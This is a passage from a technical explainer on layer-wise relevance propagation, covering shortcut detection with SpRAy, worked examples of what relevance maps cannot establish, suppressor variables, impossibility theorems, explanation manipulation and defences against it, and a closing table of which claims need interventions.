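SpRAy found four groups for the horse pictures. In one, the relevance fell on horses and riders, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it fell on tags, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

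It also revealed a shortcut that people had missed when inspecting the maps by hand. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. An intervention supported this finding too, as changing the kind of padding strongly affected the network's output.

Anders and colleagues provide software for this workflow. Zennit computes the maps, CoRelAy groups them and ViRelAy displays the groups alongside the original data. Sequences would need a different second step, since records vary in length and the same event can occur at any time. An analyst could add up the relevance for each type of event, or for each of a fixed number of periods counted back from the prediction. Totals by event type can't reveal a shortcut based on timing, and totals by period can miss a shortcut whose position varies between records.

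### When clustering misses the shortcut

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with little data and very strong links between the shortcut and the class. They compared methods for correcting image classifiers that had learned shortcuts. Many of these methods need to know which images contain the shortcut, so they ran them once with the true shortcut labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

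SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. Suppose 990 of 1,000 horse pictures have a tag. The ten without one are the most likely to reveal a different strategy, but they may be too few to form their own group. Such cases are also scarce in the validation data, which makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Delzer and Bender still found that correction methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent method adds altered copies of the training examples.

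Clustering is thus a good way to find suspicious patterns, but failing to find any does not show that the model is sound. Each suspicious pattern needs to be tested with its own intervention. If the maps of a sepsis classifier give high relevance to the code of the admitting ward, the analyst can swap the codes between records, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the predictions change accordingly. The result is harder to interpret than that of pasting a tag onto a picture of a car, because wards differ in their patients and treatments, and the swapped records may describe combinations that never occur.

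## What a relevance map cannot establish

Even with correct code, a suitable rule and good test results, a relevance map cannot establish some conclusions. A map holds one number per input, and very different models can produce the same numbers. Models with two inputs are the clearest examples because a reader can check every step by hand.

### A share is not the effect of removal

Suppose a patient has had two tests for an infection, and either positive result is enough to raise the alarm. With 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one, this score does the job:

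$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

If both tests are positive, the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. If one test is missing, the score is 1 − 0, which is still 1. It drops to 0 only if both are missing.

LRP-0 gives the first neuron a relevance of 2 and the second neuron −1. The first neuron passes 1 to each test. The second neuron receives a contribution of 1 from each test and has a bias of −1, so it passes −1 to each test and 1 to the bias. Each test therefore ends up with 0, and the bias gets the whole score of 1. Alpha-1-beta-0 gives the whole score to the first neuron, which makes the only positive contribution, so each test gets 0.5.

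A reader who takes the zeros to mean that the tests don't matter will be wrong about removing both. A reader who takes 0.5 as the effect of removing one test will be wrong about that. Two other models also give this patient a score of 1:

| Model | Score without one test | Score without both | LRP-0 | Alpha-1-beta-0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either test suffices (above) | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
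| Both needed: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Additive: $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Alpha-1-beta-0 produces the same map for all three. The LRP-0 maps differ, but only because part of the relevance stays with the biases. If the rule spreads that part equally over the inputs, all three LRP-0 maps also become 0.5 and 0.5.

A relevance map also depends on how the network computes its score. For inputs of zero or more, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ gives the same score as the first model. But its hidden neuron outputs zero for this patient, so alpha-1-beta-0 now assigns all the relevance to the output bias and none to the tests. This violates "implementation invariance", which Sarpong and Commey list among the axioms for attribution methods: models that compute the same function should get the same attributions.

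Defenders of LRP can fairly answer that it was not meant to predict the effect of removing inputs. Higgs and colleagues likewise conclude from their comparison on the Lorenz-63 system that families of methods address different questions and do not approximate one true explanation. But this means that a relevance map should not be read, as it commonly is, as showing how the output would change if an input were removed. To find out whether a classifier depends on a diagnosis that appears at ten visits, the analyst has to delete it from all ten.

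### Interactions between inputs

In the model that needs both tests, each positive result counts only because the other is positive too. One number per input can't express this, but four runs of the model can:

$$I = S(\text{both}) - S(\text{without } x_1) - S(\text{without } x_2) + S(\text{without both})$$

The result is 1 if the model needs both tests, −1 if either suffices and 0 if their effects add up. 100 readings form 4,950 pairs, so in practice the analyst will check only a few suspicious ones. The analyst can use the map to choose candidates, but the zeros above show that a pair can matter without ranking high. In an LSTM, gates multiply signals at every step, so interactions occur throughout the network, and the signal-take-all rule gives the gates no relevance for their part in them.

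Some extensions of LRP assign relevance to pairs. BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced, explains why a network finds two inputs similar. The network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the similarity is the dot product of the two lists. BiLRP propagates this product back from pairs of neurons to pairs of inputs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) gives an equivalent recipe that uses only ordinary LRP maps:

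$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Here $\Phi_k$ is component $k$ of the embedding, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one map by every entry of the other. Suppose sentences A and B have two words each and the embedding has two components. The maps for the first component are (2, 1) for A and (3, 0) for B, and the maps for the second are (0, 1) for A and (−1, 2) for B.

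| | First word of B | Second word of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First word of A | 6 | 0 |
| Second word of A | 2 | 2 |

The entries add up to 10, which is the dot product of the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, 1). Most of the similarity comes from the two first words.

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) applies BiLRP to text and notes that the method's robustness depends on that of the underlying LRP maps. BiLRP also produces a lot of output, with 10,000 numbers for two records of 100 readings each. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* merges pixels into patches and hides values near zero to keep its maps readable. An analyst could use BiLRP on an LSTM's final hidden states to see why the network represents two patients similarly. It would not show which two words in a sentence depend on each other in a classifier's score, and the four-run comparison is still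 the simplest tool for that.

### Inputs that carry no information about the class

A model can make good use of an input that is useless on its own. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The class is a signal of +1 or −1. The first feature measures the signal plus some noise, and the second measures only the noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best score is $x_1 - x_2$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Here are two patients of the positive class:

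| Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score | LRP-0 | Alpha-1-beta-0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4, −3 | 1, 0 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2, 3 | 0, 1 |

For the second patient, alpha-1-beta-0 assigns the entire score to the feature that carries no information about the class. LRP-0 assigns that feature the larger share and makes the informative feature look like evidence against the class.

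In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) describe how relevance could mislead a clinician. In their example, a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's normal level differs between them. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees relevance on sex may then wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

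One benchmark used pictures of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The benchmark had 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths. Linear classifiers trained on these datasets reached near-perfect accuracy at the highest strength. Even then, both LRP-0 and alpha-2-beta-1 put considerable relevance on the upper right corner, which had no signal, and much less on the lower left, which had the signal without the distractor.

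A deletion test does not reveal that $x_2$ is a suppressor. Without $x_2$, the model can no longer remove the noise and its accuracy falls, so $x_2$ also appears important in the test. Wilming and colleagues (2023) derive the size of this effect for the best possible linear classifier, and it is above zero whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, require that any feature a method marks as important have a statistical association with the target. They list LRP among the many methods that fail this requirement, arguing that its scores for a linear model reduce to the model's weights. Strictly, LRP-0 returns each weight times its input, but the suppressor still gets relevance whenever its value isn't zero.

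The usual reply is that a map describes the model, not the data. In their comparison of methods for recurrent networks, Arras and colleagues say that such explanations are meant to reflect only the model's "point of view" on one input, without using the data's distribution. On that reading, 4 and −3 are correct because the model computed 4 − 3.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of LRP, but accepting it means giving up most of what people want to use maps for. Haufe and colleagues accept that attribution methods mostly aim to identify the features a model uses, but they object that this doesn't explain how or why the model uses them. If a map assigns relevance to a protected attribute in a hiring model, the model may be exploiting the attribute, or it may be subtracting the attribute's influence from other features so that the score no longer depends on it. The map looks the same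 in both cases, although they call for opposite responses.

The example also shows that editing a record differs from changing the patient. Raising $x_2$ in the record while leaving $x_1$ alone lowers the score, whereas an increase in the noise itself raises both features and leaves the score unchanged. Neither change affects the disease. Treating a highlighted symptom as a target for treatment is a similar mistake, because a drug that brings down a fever may lower a sepsis score without curing the infection.

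Methods that use the training data can avoid assigning relevance to suppressors. One of them, PatternAttribution, keeps the deep Taylor decomposition framework but estimates the noise from the data and uses it as the reference point. In the linear example, the suppressor then receives no relevance. However, the map becomes less specific to the individual case. In the 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues found that PatternAttribution's maps of single pictures closely matched its average map and barely resembled the pictures themselves.

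Requiring a statistical association can also exclude informative features. Suppose a label depends only on whether two binary readings agree, and each reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Neither reading alone is associated with the label, so the requirement would rule out crediting either, although together they determine it. The 2023 analysis leaves such interactions to future work. Checking whether the features highlighted by a map are associated with the label is still useful, but a feature that fails the check may be informative in combination with others.

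### An impossibility theorem, and whether it covers LRP

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from an attribution about a model's behaviour near one input. For instance, would the score rise or fall if a reading went up a little? They treat this as a test that sees only the attribution and must choose between two possible behaviours. Its specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Their theorem gives

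$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete: the attributions add up to the score minus the average score over a chosen set of baseline inputs.
- The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets what it would get from its own function alone.
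- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. With one feature and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(x)-f(0)$. If $f(2)=3$ and $f(0)=1$, the attribution is 2 whether the curve is rising or falling at $x=2$. More generally, one can fix any behaviour near the input and still give the attribution any value by changing the curve further away.

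The theorem concerns what users can't learn from Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which satisfy both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem as stated does not cover LRP, which has no baseline and whose relevances add up to the score minus whatever the biases and the stabiliser absorb. The alpha-beta rules also depend on the network's wiring, whereas the theorem treats an attribution as a property of the function the model computes. In a ReLU network where LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input, the theorem's conclusion fails for very small changes. Dividing a relevance by its (non-zero) input gives the exact slope, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is enough to answer the question perfectly if the change is small enough.

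This helps little with an LSTM, where relevance and gradient can disagree. Suppose a gate $\sigma(2-2x)$ multiplies a signal $x$, so that raising $x$ strengthens the signal but closes the gate. At $x=2$ the score is 0.24, and signal-take-all assigns all of it to $x$. The relevance of $x$ is therefore positive, even though raising $x$ to 2.1 lowers the score to 0.21. Rules that pass the biases' share on to the inputs have the same problem. In a network with one input, they make the relevance equal to the score, whatever the slope.

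The theorem is about the worst case, and a trained network may not be one, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to judge whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output reacted to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method they tested did well on images, and they did not test LRP.

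Their remedy is to query the model directly. If the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries already give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. For one reading in a patient's record, though, trying a handful of values is cheap and answers the question that the map leaves open.

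### Equally good models with different maps

Suppose two monitors, with standardised readings $x_1$ and $x_2$, record a patient's heart rate and always agree. Three models with the scores $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1-9x_2$ then give the same output for every real record. When the standardised heart rate is 1, their LRP-0 maps are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). Each map is correct for its own model, but none shows which monitor matters for the prediction task, because that question has no answer when the monitors always agree.

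*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models for which the features differ in order of importance. Any ranking that stays the same across these models is wrong about at least one of them, so a faithful ranking has to change from model to model. The remaining option is to leave the features unranked. Neighbouring minutes of a heart-rate record are strongly correlated, so the minute with the highest relevance may change if the hospital retrains its classifier. Adding up the relevance over an hour should give a steadier result.

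The same freedom allows deliberate deception. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a developer can train a model to produce almost any explanation. Real data occupy a thin slice of all possible inputs, and a model's slopes in directions that leave the slice have no effect on its predictions for real data. The score $10x_1-9x_2$ is a crude example, because anyone can expose it by feeding it a record in which the monitors disagree. An auditor should therefore have access to the model, not just the maps its owner supplies.

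### Altered inputs

Someone who controls the input can change the map without changing the model. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found that hardly visible changes to a picture could make its map resemble one they had chosen in advance, such as the map of a different picture. They tested six explanation methods on the image network VGG-16, with 100 pictures for each, including LRP with alpha-1-beta-0 in all layers but the first. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs as a whole barely changed. They got comparable results on three other image networks.

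"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" attributes the fragility of relevance maps to curvature. The inputs that give the same score as the original form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way while the score stays constant. ReLU networks are an extreme case because their surfaces have kinks.

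Their defence rounds off the kinks. It replaces ReLU by the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

but only for computing the map, so the predictions stay as they were. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the alpha-beta rule.) A smaller $\beta$ means a smoother curve, and Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in the normalised gradient shrinks in proportion to it. With $\beta$ around 1, the original maps largely reappeared, including those of LRP. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still target the smoothed method, but with much less success.

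An LSTM has no kinks to round off, since tanh and the sigmoid are already smooth. It may still be vulnerable, because curvature also depends on the weights, and large weights make a sigmoid nearly as abrupt as a step. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test recurrent networks. Their alternative defence, which averages the maps of several slightly noisy copies of the input, would work unchanged with an LSTM, but it takes 10 to 50 times as much computation as a single map.

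### Which claims need more than a map

The left column assumes that the code passes its checks and that the analyst reports the rule and the starting score.

| Claims a map can support | Claims that need an intervention or another method |
| --- | --- |
| Under this rule, the 3 a.m. heart rate received 30% of the score. | The score would fall by 30% without that reading. Remove it and run the model again. |
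| The reading has positive relevance for the predicted class. | A higher reading would raise the score. Try several values. |
| Two words both have high relevance. | The words matter only together. Compare the scores with both, with each alone and with neither. |
| An input received no relevance along the paths that the rule follows. | The input has no influence. Vary it, because it may act through a gate, and remove it together with inputs that could stand in for it. |
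| The model's calculation used the patient's sex. | Sex is associated with the disease. Test this in the data. |
| A symptom counted toward the diagnosis. | Treating the symptom would help the patient. This needs clinical evidence. |
| The maps for two classes differ. | A particular input decided between the classes. Explain the difference between their scores, then change the input. |
| Relevance often falls on the ward code, so a shortcut is possible. | The model relies on the ward code. Swap the codes between records. |
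| This network gave most of the relevance to one sensor. | Any good model would need that sensor. Retrain several networks, with and without it. |
| A map that the auditor computed shows little relevance on a protected attribute. | The model treats groups fairly. Compare its predictions and errors across groups. |
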